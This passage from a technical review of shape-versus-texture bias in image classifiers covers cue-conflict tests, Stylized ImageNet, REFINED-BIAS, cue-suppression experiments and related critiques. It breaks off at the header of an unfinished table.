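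Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click one of 16 icons. The experimenters asked them to click the category they saw, and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, they mapped ImageNet's 1,000 classes onto the same 16 categories. With $n_s$ answers that match the shape and $n_t$ that match the texture, the score is

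$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Answers that match neither do not count. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

The CNNs had also done worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings of the same objects. Geirhos and colleagues put less weight on those results because such pictures look very different from the photographs the networks were trained on. They hoped style transfer would keep the images closer to natural ones.

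The human score partly reflects a preference for shape, but people could also hardly recognise the textures in the time they had. When the experimenters told another ten people to ignore the shapes and click the texture category, the participants still mostly clicked the shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculated from the same data that the participants chose the right texture on only 14.2% of images, compared with 6.25% expected from guessing.

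### Stylized ImageNet

To test whether a CNN could learn to rely on shape over texture, Geirhos and colleagues re-rendered every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the resulting dataset, Stylized ImageNet, texture carries almost no information about the class. They used a different style-transfer technique for the test images, so that a network could not do well on the test merely by learning the artifacts of one technique.

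A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized ImageNet scored 81% for shape, compared with 22% for the standard version. A further test used BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 limited to small patches of the image, to check that classifying Stylized ImageNet requires more than texture. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet but only 10.0% on Stylized ImageNet, where the full ResNet-50 reached 79.0%.

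The networks trained by Geirhos and colleagues give only weak support for their other claim, that a stronger shape bias improves accuracy and robustness. The ResNet-50 trained only on stylized images had a top-1 accuracy of 60.2% on ordinary ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. A version trained on both stylized and ordinary images, and then on ordinary ImageNet again, reached 76.7%. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* reports a shape score of 22.9% for this version, almost the same as the standard network's 22.2%, so a lasting preference for shape does not explain its higher accuracy.

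The results on distorted photographs are similar. On an index of errors over 15 kinds of corruption, where lower is better, the standard network scored 76.7 and the network trained only on stylized images scored 77.3. Training on both collections lowered the index to 69.3, although the resulting network had a shape score of only 37%. The greater variety of training images may explain this improvement better than shape preference does.

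### Recipe and architecture

A preference for texture isn't built into CNNs. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images with conflicting cues to name either the shape or the texture. Some of these images were Navon figures, large letters made of copies of a small letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer examples to do so.

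Hermann and colleagues then looked for the cause in the standard recipe for training networks on ImageNet, which shows the network random crops as small as 8% of the photograph. A small crop often cuts through the object's outline but keeps plenty of its texture. The table shows the effect of cumulative changes to the recipe for ResNet-50.

| Training recipe | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape score | ImageNet accuracy |
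|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + these changes on more images | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

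Colour distortion and blur raised the shape score by 11 points without lowering accuracy, so two networks with the same architecture and accuracy can differ in how much they rely on shape. Two other ResNet-50s differed more, although their accuracies were similar (75.8% and 76.3%). The first scored 21.9% for shape, and the second, which was trained for longer and with heavier augmentation, scored 40.4%. A ResNet-50 trained without labels but with the same heavy augmentation scored 37.0%, which suggests that the augmentation mattered more than the training objective.

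Changing the architecture had less effect in these experiments. A ResNet-50 with every convolution replaced by self-attention over small neighbourhoods scored 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the original. Each of these scores is based on about 750 shape or texture answers, so its standard error is about 1.5 points, and a difference of three points could easily be chance. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%.

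The same architecture can get quite different scores in different software. Geirhos and colleagues' original AlexNet scored 42.9%, but they later reported 25.3% for a version in another software library. This 18-point gap is larger than most of the gaps between architectures, so a score for "AlexNet" describes only one trained copy.

Vision transformers score in the same range as CNNs. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, six networks with self-attention scored between 21% and 34% when they could answer with any ImageNet class. The CNNs ResNet-50 and Inception V3 scored 19% and 56% under the same rule. The transformers had trained with heavier augmentation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

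The same researchers tested two families of ViT trained on much larger collections: OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with their captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. They froze three image encoders from each family and trained a linear ImageNet classifier on each. All three DINOv2 encoders and one OpenCLIP encoder significantly preferred shape, while the shape preference of the other two OpenCLIP encoders did not differ significantly from 50%. Because the classifier worked directly on the encoder's output, these results do not show how a prompt's wording might change the preference of a model that takes both text and images.

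Researchers still use cue-conflict images to judge new ways of training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) includes them among its tests of image classifiers trained with help from a frozen language model. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a ResNet-34 partly to imitate a network trained on event-camera recordings. An event camera registers only changes in brightness, so it captures edges more reliably than surface texture. The imitating network's answers moved substantially towards shape, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 73.9% to 69.7%. It also lost accuracy faster than the standard network when they cut photographs into tiles and shuffled them. Citing Burgert and colleagues' removal experiments, Kihara and colleagues describe their result as a change in preference and not necessarily in reliance.

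### Texture outside the object

Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, while the object fills only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022) suspected that this imbalance pushes the score towards texture (*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*).

They began with artificial pictures in which each class had two of ten features: three shapes, three textures and circles in four colours. After training a ResNet-18 on these classes, they showed it pictures that combined features from different classes. It tended to choose the class whose feature covered more pixels. When they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preferences reversed. After accounting for size, they found no general preference for shape, texture or colour. A feature also had less influence if its appearance varied more or if it was missing from some of the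 training pictures.

Wolff and Wolff then edited Geirhos and colleagues' images and gave them to a standard ResNet-50, without retraining it.

| Test images | Shape score | Answers matching shape or texture |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 65.8% |
| Landscape around the object | 55.2% | 58.8% |
| White around the object | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| White, without incomplete shapes | 72.8% | 66.5% |
| White, object at half size | 87.7% | 57.1% |
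| White, object at quarter size | 89.1% | 42.7% |

Shrinking the object favours shape because halving its width and height halves the length of its outline but cuts its textured area to a quarter. Across these edits, one unchanged network goes from a strong preference for texture to an even stronger preference for shape. The score therefore depends on both the network and the images.

A white surround isn't neutral either, because it gives the object an unusually sharp outline. The landscape is a fairer background, and even there the network chose shape slightly more often than texture. Geirhos and colleagues had earlier tested CNNs on texture-filled silhouettes against a white background, and the CNNs still preferred texture, though less strongly. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference to contours inside the object, such as a cat's eyes, which style transfer keeps and a silhouette lacks.

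This objection weakens the claim that ImageNet-trained CNNs prefer texture in general. It weakens the comparison with people less, because people scored 96% on the original images with all the surrounding texture. Wolff and Wolff measured the effect of masking on only one network and didn't test people on the edited images.

### Two percentages behind one ratio

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* criticises the score as well as the images. A network that identifies the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% gets a shape score of 80%. A network that identifies the shape on 80% and the texture on 20% gets the same score, although this second network recognises both cues far more often.

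A network's score can therefore rise because it has become worse at recognising texture. In Hermann and colleagues' results, a ResNet-50 trained to predict how far each photograph had been rotated scored 32.3% for shape, about ten points more than the 21.9% of a network trained on labels. Yet it named the shape on 14.2% of images, hardly more than the other network's 13.5%. Most of the difference came from texture answers, which fell from 48.2% to 29.8%. By contrast, the network in the table of training recipes above did get better at naming shapes, with its share of shape answers rising from 11.7% to 38.3%.

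Results also depend on which labels the experimenter permits. Suppose a network ranks rabbit first, cat second and dog third. If only cat and dog are allowed, its answer becomes "cat", and it gets credit for a cat's shape although it would have answered "rabbit". *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* reports that, averaged over a range of CNNs, accuracy on cue-conflict images was 20% for shape and 30% for texture with restricted labels, but 4% and 21% with all 1,000 classes. The ratio can move in either direction. With all classes allowed, ResNet-50's shape score fell from 22% to 19%, while that of a network trained to resist adversarial perturbations (tiny changes designed to cause errors) rose from 74% to 90%.

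Restricting the labels does have the advantage of giving networks the same 16 categories that people had to choose from, which helps when comparing the two.

### REFINED-BIAS: outlines and patches on separate images

The researchers' replacement test, REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue by itself. It uses ten classes with a distinctive shape, such as hourglass and iPod, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberry and cheetah, with 300 images per class.

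To make a shape image, a program separates the object from its background, blurs the object's interior to suppress texture, and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches of four sizes from inside the object and rearranges them, so no part of the outline remains. The researchers then removed poor images by hand, although their main results were much the same without this step.

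They measure sensitivity to each cue by the mean reciprocal rank of the right class among all the network's classes:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the rank of the correct class when the network's scores for image $i$ are sorted from highest to lowest. First place counts as 1, second as 0.5 and hundredth as 0.01, so near misses get partial credit. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities, and the researchers report it alongside both sensitivities.

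Eighty-eight participants each classified 100 images to test whether people could recognise the cues. Of these, 66 saw the new images, and 22 saw the older ones and had to name both the shape and the texture. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between participants. It is 1 when they all agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

| Images | Cue | Human accuracy | Agreement between people | Average CNN accuracy, all labels |
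|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFINED-BIAS | Shape | 99% | 0.98 | 46% |
| REFINED-BIAS | Texture | 87% | 0.80 | 63% |
| Cue conflict | Shape | 78% | 0.73 | 4% |
| Cue conflict | Texture | 42% | 0.29 | 21% |

Both people and CNNs recognise the new images much more often, so a test using them depends less on guesses about barely legible pictures. People are still better with the shapes and CNNs with the textures, so part of the original contrast remains with cleaner cues. However, people again chose from a short list, while the networks chose from all their classes.

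BagNets provide a check on the new images because they can't use any feature larger than a small patch. The version with patches of 9 by 9 pixels had a texture sensitivity of 0.72 but a shape sensitivity of only 0.05. Recognizing the outlines evidently requires a network to combine information over a wider area.

### Which rankings change

The new measure changes the order of several networks. The first table compares ResNet-50s with different training.

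| Training of ResNet-50 | Cue-conflict shape score, restricted labels | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Modern recipe with mixed images | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet and Stylized ImageNet | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The adversarially trained network has by far the highest cue-conflict score of these networks but is the worst at recognising isolated shapes. The network trained with the modern recipe, which blends training photographs or pastes parts of one into another, is the most sensitive to both shape and texture, but its cue-conflict score is slightly below the standard network's.

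Changing the architecture also produces reversals.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Cue-conflict shape score, all labels | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 27% | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Inception V3 | 77.3% | 56% | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| ViT-B | 79.0% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Swin-S | 82.9% | 21% | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| CMT-B | 84.5% | 33% | 0.89 | 0.62 |

Swin-S, a transformer that applies attention within small windows, has a much lower cue-conflict score than ViT-B but higher shape sensitivity. CMT-B, which combines convolution with attention, has the highest shape sensitivity of the five but about the same cue-conflict score as ViT-B.

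REFINED-BIAS also resolves a contradiction about how shape preference relates to accuracy. More accurate networks tend to have lower cue-conflict shape scores among ResNet-50s that differ only in training, but higher scores among networks with different architectures. With REFINED-BIAS, shape preference is associated with higher accuracy in both comparisons.

The argument that REFINED-BIAS is the more accurate test is weaker. The researchers judged it by whether it matched their expectations for five kinds of training. They expected four to raise shape preference and adversarial training to leave it unchanged, and they found this pattern. But when they used classes with less distinctive shapes and textures, none of the four expected increases was significant and the effect of adversarial training was, so the results depend on which classes are in the test. The test's white outlines on black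 are also still unlike ordinary photographs, so a network trained with heavy augmentation may do well on them because it tolerates strange images rather than because it relies more on shape.

### Isolated cues and competing cues

REFINED-BIAS images contain no conflict, so they test whether a cue is sufficient for classification. A network may classify equally well from either of two cues alone but still rely more on one when they conflict. In the earlier hypothetical example, models 3 and 4 both reach 90% with either cue alone, so a test with isolated cues would give each a preference of 50%. When the cues conflict, model 3 always follows cue A and model 4 follows it half the time, so only a test with both cues in the same image can distinguish the two models.

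The cue-conflict test can still show which cue wins on a given set of images, and whether two observers differ on that set. Interpreting such a difference requires the shares of shape and texture answers as well as their ratio, and both observers must have chosen from the same labels. The test remains useful for comparing models such as ResNet-101 and Inception V3, whose cue-conflict scores are 29 points apart even though their accuracies differ by 0.1 points and their sensitivities to isolated cues by less than 0.04. The two models may weigh shape and texture differently when the cues conflict, or they may react differently to the distortions from style transfer. Repeating the comparison with Wolff and Wolff's masked images would help separate these explanations.

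## Removing shape, texture or colour and measuring the loss

A network that follows texture when texture and shape conflict may still classify ordinary photographs mostly by shape. To test this, researchers try to remove one cue at a time. But no operation removes exactly one cue, and groups that used different operations to remove shape and texture have reached opposite conclusions about CNNs.

### Small patches in any order

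Early evidence came from networks that can't use the arrangement of an image's parts. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNets by replacing many of ResNet-50's 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, so that each value in the last convolutional layer depends only on a small square of the image. The network scores every class for each square, averages the scores over all squares, and applies softmax to the averages, so the order of the squares doesn't affect the result.

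A BagNet using patches of 17 by 17 pixels reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as AlexNet. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each 2% of the image, it reached 87.6%, compared with 90.1% for VGG-16. Small patches are therefore enough to nearly match the accuracy of an ordinary CNN. This doesn't show that ordinary CNNs work the same way, so Brendel and Bethge also compared the behaviour of BagNets and ordinary CNNs.

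They scrambled photographs with an algorithm that matches Gram matrices and ignores layout. People had trouble recognising many of the results, but VGG-16 still scored 79.4%. That figure may flatter VGG-16, because the algorithm works by matching statistics of a network's activations, and it is known to fail with ResNets. A second comparison avoids this problem. In a BagNet, the effects of hiding several well-separated patches simply add up:

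$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the score of a class and $\delta_i$ is the change that hides patch $i$. VGG-16 nearly followed this rule for patches more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks followed it less closely, so they combine distant parts of the image in ways a BagNet can't.

A network limited to small patches of an image, such as 33 × 33 pixels, may rely on the shapes of parts as well as on texture. BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks, and the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background. The fingers appear because people hold the fish up to be photographed.

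### Four operations in place of a conflict

Burgert and colleagues built their test around this distinction between local shape and texture. They object that the cue-conflict test leaves out colour and does not separate the most conspicuous cue from the one a network depends on. The texture in its images also includes colours and pieces of contour, and it covers the background as well as the object, as Wolff and Wolff had pointed out. People in the original experiment answered by clicking silhouette-like icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

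Instead of setting cues against each other, Burgert and colleagues weaken one at a time:

- To suppress global shape, they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffle the tiles.
- To suppress local shape, they do the same with a 6 by 6 grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide.
- To suppress texture, they apply a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours and gives most weight to neighbours of similar colour. This smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
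- To suppress colour, they convert the image to greyscale.

The finer shuffle, which uses a 6 by 6 grid, cuts up parts as well as rearranging them. Only about 3% of the possible 33-pixel squares in an image lie entirely within one tile of that grid, compared with about 44% for the 3 by 3 grid. Even a network that ignores how parts are arranged could therefore lose accuracy.

Burgert and colleagues checked the operations on 800 ImageNet photographs. They measured texture by local variation in brightness and by the energy in fine detail, and shape by how well edges and brightness gradients matched the original at the same positions. By these measures, the 6 by 6 shuffle removed more of the shape than the bilateral filter removed of the texture. The shuffle left 18% of the shape and 100% of the texture, while the filter left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape. The texture measures stop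 at 100%, so they can't show any fine detail that the shuffle adds along the edges of the tiles.

### Twenty people and twelve networks

The main experiment used 50 images from each of 16 broad categories, such as dog, airplane and oven. Twenty people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and chose a category from an alphabetical list or clicked "not clear". Each person saw only one of the five versions of an image.

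The twelve networks classified the same images. Burgert and colleagues added up each network's softmax probabilities for the ImageNet classes in each category, and counted an answer as correct only if the right category got more than half of the total. The table gives each network's accuracy on intact images and the percentage of that accuracy that remained after each operation. The ImageNet column shows approximate accuracy on all 1,000 classes.

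| Observer | ImageNet | Intact images | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 74% | 95.4% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer recipe | 80% | 93.1% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 82% | 93.4% | 93.8% | 60.6% | 91.0% | 96.1% |
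| ConvNeXtV2 | 83–84% | 94.0% | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 84% | 85.6% | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 79% | 93.2% | 92.6% | 42.3% | 89.7% | 95.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 75% | 88.1% | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ConvMixer | 82% | 87.4% | 92.0% | 43.7% | 81.5% | 89.1% |
| ViT | 83% | 92.9% | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| DeiT | 83% | 93.2% | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
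| Swin | 83% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP ViT | 78% | 93.6% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 and Swin score within a point of each other on intact images, but differ by about 41 points when local shape is suppressed. The ResNet keeps 28% of its accuracy and is right on about 26% of the images, while Swin keeps 71% and is right on about 67%.

The 6 by 6 shuffle reduced performance the most for every observer, including people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. They suggest that earlier cue-conflict results may have reflected local shape that style transfer copied along with the texture. CLIP, a transformer trained on images paired with text, had the profile of losses closest to people's.

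The ViT's profile is almost the same as that of the ResNet-50 trained with the newer recipe. The two ResNet-50s have very different profiles despite sharing an architecture, so the profiles don't divide neatly into CNNs and transformers.

The scoring rule makes the drops look somewhat larger because it gives no credit for a correct answer with 45% confidence. When Burgert and colleagues accepted the top category at any confidence, the figure for local shape rose from 28% to 36% for the standard ResNet-50 and from 65% to 75% for ConvNeXtV2, leaving the gap between them about the same.

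### Images that a ResNet-50 found easy

The standard ResNet-50 is slightly more accurate than Swin in this test because of the images and broad categories used. Burgert and colleagues mostly chose the ImageNet validation photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. On the whole validation set, their standard ResNet-50 scores 74.2% and Swin about 83%.

The effect on the measured falls is harder to predict. Dividing by an inflated baseline makes a network seem to lose more, but a network that starts out very confident can lose a lot of confidence before its answer changes, so the selection might also make the fall measured for a ResNet-50 smaller.

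Averaged over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the standard ResNet-50 kept 24% of its accuracy with local shape suppressed, close to the 28% it kept on the selected images. With texture suppressed, it kept only 62%, compared with 80% on the selected images. The results on the selected images therefore understated the loss from suppressing texture by nearly half, because the images were easy, their categories were broad, or both. The larger loss on all of ImageNet is consistent with its many dog breeds, whose coats help to distinguish them. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. Exceptions such as corn, zebras, guacamole and stone walls depended unusually little on local shape.

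EfficientNetV2 and the ResNet-50 with the newer recipe are a better-matched pair in the table. Their accuracies differ by one point on ImageNet and by 0.1 points on the test images. With local shape suppressed, the ResNet keeps 62% of its accuracy and EfficientNetV2 keeps 42%, but they are within three points of each other on the other three operations. Both are CNNs, so this gap isn't a difference between CNNs and transformers. It could come from the architecture, the recipe or the random seed, since there is only one trained copy of each.

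### Seams between the tiles

A shuffled image also has straight edges where the tiles meet, and some networks may react to these edges more than to the missing shape. To test this, Burgert and colleagues copied two-pixel-wide strips along the tile boundaries of a shuffled image onto the intact photograph. This adds the edges but leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged. The table gives the remaining accuracy for an 8 by 8 grid.

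| Network | Seams only | Full shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, newer recipe | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 91% | 35% |

The seams alone reduce the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by almost half. They account for about two-thirds of the loss from the full shuffle in the ResNet-50 with the newer recipe, and about a seventh in ConvNeXtV2. The strips also interrupt real contours, so part of their effect may be a loss of shape. Even so, the newer ResNet-50 and ConvNeXtV2 lose almost the same amount of accuracy from the full shuffle, apparently for different reasons.

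Seams may affect some networks less because they were trained with CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and so produces the same kind of straight edge. According to the recipes that Burgert and colleagues compiled, eight of the twelve networks were trained with CutMix. The four trained without it (the standard ResNet-50, EfficientNet, EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV3) have the lowest accuracy under local shape suppression, at 22% to 42%. The other eight keep 44% to 76%.

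This doesn't prove that CutMix is responsible, because the two groups also differ in architecture and other training choices, and Burgert and colleagues caution that no single source documents every recipe. They also acknowledge that similarities between their operations and the networks' augmentations may have affected the results. A network trained on images with pasted rectangles might tolerate shuffled tiles without relying any less on local shape in an intact photograph.

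### Photographs, medical images and aerial views

The cues that a network learns to use depend on what its training images offer. Burgert and colleagues kept the architecture and the basic recipe fixed and trained ResNet-50s on five collections each of ordinary photographs, medical images and remote-sensing images. To compare collections with different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy:

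$$R = \frac{A_{\text{suppressed}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

$R$ is 1 if suppression does no harm and 0 if accuracy falls to chance.

On ordinary photographs, shuffling the tiles reduced performance by far the most, and the other two operations had little effect. On medical images, converting to greyscale reduced performance substantially for most collections, which fits the importance of colour in diagnosing skin lesions and reading stained tissue. One of the five collections consists of chest X-rays, which have no colour. The bilateral filter reduced performance more on remote-sensing images than in the other two domains. Many remote-sensing classes, such as fields and residential areas, look like repeating patterns from above. Greyscale also had a clear effect on these images.

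In the main comparison, the networks for photographs were pretrained on ImageNet, while the medical and remote-sensing networks started from random weights. Burgert and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on the photographs, and these relied even more on local shape under mild shuffling. The network trained on a flower collection was an exception under heavy shuffling, keeping comparatively high accuracy.

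Starting from ImageNet weights also changed how much the remote-sensing networks relied on each cue. In some cases they lost up to 7% more from shuffled tiles and up to 20% less from the removal of texture or colour. Two networks with the same architecture and final task can therefore rely on cues to different degrees because of earlier training.

The averages hide large differences within each domain. Removing texture hurt the networks trained on blood cells and tissue slides, but had relatively little effect on those trained on retinal scans and skin lesions. The retinal network classified only 57.5% of intact images correctly, so it had little accuracy to lose, and its rescaled figures are less certain.

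Burgert and colleagues also removed two cues at once from the ordinary photographs. Accuracy was highest with only shape left and lower with only texture, and colour alone was almost useless. This helps to rule out that a cue seemed unimportant only because another could replace it.

### Stronger filters and other shuffles

Whether shape or texture appears more important can depend on how each is removed. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification*, tested 43 classifiers on 1,200 images from 16 ImageNet categories. They removed texture with 16,384 steps of edge-enhancing diffusion, which spreads colour along edges but hardly across them. To remove shape, they divided each image into 32 irregular cells and filled each cell with a piece from a random position in the same image.

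| Network | Intact images | Texture removed | Shape removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 98.3% | 22.8% | 77.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 98.9% | 32.6% | 84.8% |
| ConvFormer | 99.4% | 47.7% | 95.5% |
| Swin-B | 99.4% | 68.3% | 91.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.4% | 69.9% | 93.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 97.2% | 79.9% | 75.8% |

Here the CNNs lose far more without texture than without shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found. All 15 ImageNet-trained networks in the main table, including the transformers, also lose more without texture. Four of the five models in that table trained on images and text did better without texture than without shape.

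The table also shows that ConvFormer, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B all score 99.4% on intact images, but without texture ConvFormer's accuracy falls about 20 points further than that of the other two.

The 32 cells are about as large on average as the 36 tiles of a 6 by 6 grid, so the size of the pieces can't explain why one shuffle does much more damage than the other. Heinert and colleagues compared several shuffles on their own networks. Average accuracy was 85% with irregular cells, 69% with a regular 8 by 8 grid, and 34% with diamond-shaped tiles about the same size as the square ones. The shape of the pieces also affected which networks appeared to rely more on shape. The networks' ranking by shape preference had a correlation of 0.91 with their ranking in the cue-conflict test when the pieces were irregular cells, but −0.30 when they were diamonds.

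### A common scale for damage

Ning Jiang and colleagues (not the Jiang group that compared sufficient patches) object to Burgert's experiment because an operation that destroys more information about the class will usually reduce accuracy more, whatever the network relies on. Low-level measures of shape don't solve this problem, because moving a photograph five pixels sideways sharply lowers its edge and gradient scores without changing what it shows.

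Their remedy is the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which estimates how much harder the classes are to tell apart after an operation.

1. They divide each image at three scales into 21 overlapping regions and describe each region with wavelets, which record the amount of detail at several sizes and orientations.
2. They reduce these descriptions to at most 512 components. Linear discriminant analysis then finds up to 15 directions along which the 16 categories of clean images are furthest apart.
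3. They place the suppressed images in the same space, without adjusting it to them.
4. They compare how well the categories separate before and after suppression.

If $z_i$ is the position of image $i$, $\mu_k$ the average position of the $n_k$ images in category $k$, and $\mu$ the average of all images, separability is

$$J = \frac{S_B}{S_W} = \frac{\sum_k n_k \lVert \mu_k - \mu \rVert^2}{\sum_k \sum_{i \in k} \lVert z_i - \mu_k \rVert^2}$$

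$J$ is large when the categories are far apart and each one is compact. The index is then

$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{suppressed}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

If $J$ falls from 4 to 1, for example, SDI is 0.75.

Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly instead of cutting it up. They varied the strength of each. At settings with similar SDI, all five CNNs lost more accuracy under blur than under grid distortion, the opposite of Burgert's result mentioned earlier.

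### How much of the reversal comes from matching

Most of the reversal was present before any matching. Four of the five CNNs kept less accuracy under blur when each operation was applied at one representative setting, chosen without regard to SDI.

| Network | Accuracy kept under blur | Accuracy kept under distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64% | 72% |
| ConvNeXt | 64% | 75% |
| InceptionV3 | 67% | 70% |
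| MobileNetV4 | 71% | 72% |
| EfficientNet | 75% | 73% |

Only EfficientNet changed sides when the settings were matched. For the other four, the new operations were enough to reverse Burgert's order.

Changing the shape operation probably mattered more than changing the texture operation. Burgert and colleagues had also tried Gaussian blur and rotating tiles in place, and found much the same patterns as with their main operations. Grid distortion differs more from a shuffle than rotating tiles does, because it leaves no seams and keeps neighbouring parts together. Its scores for edge similarity (0.22) and gradient correlation (0.02) are about as low as those of the 6 by 6 shuffle (0.21 and 0.15), but it leaves a ResNet-50 with 72% of its accuracy instead of 28%. This supports the objection that low-level measures don't capture how much class information an operation destroys. It also means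 that the two groups' shape operations removed different things.

SDI also has problems as a common scale. It measures separability for wavelet descriptions, which record where detail lies in each region. A smooth distortion moves that detail, but a CNN may tolerate small shifts. SDI could then overstate how much distortion harms a CNN, so a distortion and a blur with equal SDI would not be equally harmful. That error would favour the conclusion that texture matters more. Calculating SDI for the five-pixel shift would be a simple way to test this.

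The space is also fitted to the same 800 clean images used for the baseline. With 512 components and 800 images, about 64% (512/799) of the variation along the fitted directions would lie between the categories even if the labels were random. Some of the clean separability is therefore accidental, and any change to the images could destroy that part without removing information about the class. Measuring the baseline on clean photographs outside the fitted set would correct this. Jiang and colleagues found similar trends with three other measures of separability, but that tests the choice of formula more than the choice of features. They acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the operations, networks, images and features they used.

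The most direct comparison would measure Burgert's shuffle and bilateral filter on the SDI scale, but the matched comparison covers only blur and distortion. So far, the experiments don't support a general claim that CNNs rely more on shape or more on texture, because the answer depends on which kind of shape or texture an experimenter removes and how much of it.

Unequal damage is less of a problem when two networks classify the same suppressed images. Swin's advantage over the standard ResNet-50 can't come from milder suppression, because both classified the same shuffled tiles. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the five transformers kept an average of 84% of their accuracy under blur and 84% under distortion, compared with 68% and 72% for the five CNNs. The team also used the networks' internal activations to predict people's brain responses to the original photographs, and suppression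 worsened these predictions less for the transformers than for the CNNs. Results varied considerably within both families, though. Under blur, an ImageNet-trained ViT kept 73% of its accuracy, less than the CNN EfficientNet, while another transformer, DeiT3, kept 93%.

### Following a cue through the layers

All these experiments remove a cue from the image and observe only the final answer. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) ask how deep in a network one can still undo a cue's influence by changing the activations at the cue's position.

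Wang and Lu used two image collections in which the position of a misleading cue is known. In Waterbirds, cut-out birds appear on land or water backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. UrbanCars has two misleading cues, the background and an added object. For each image, Wang and Lu made a matched version with the cue removed or replaced. They kept only the pairs in which the change lowered the network's score for its original answer by at least 0.5.

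The network processes both versions. At one layer, the experimenters take the activations at the cue's position from the version without the cue, insert them into the run with the original image, and let the network finish. If $z$ is the score with the original image, $z^{-}$ the score without the cue and $z_l$ the score after the exchange at layer $l$, withdrawability is

$$W_l = \frac{z - z_l}{z - z^{-}}$$

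Suppose a land background raises the score for "landbird" from 3 to 5. If the exchange at an early layer lowers the score to 3.2, it has undone 90% of the background's effect, and $W_l$ is 0.9. If the exchange at a later layer lowers the score only to 4.8, $W_l$ is 0.1. Wang and Lu call it lock-in when $W_l$ stays at or below 0.2 for three consecutive layers. They also measure locality, the share of the difference between the two runs that is still at the cue's original position.

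| Images | Network | Pairs where locality falls first | Pairs with lock-in | Median depth of lock-in (middle half of pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
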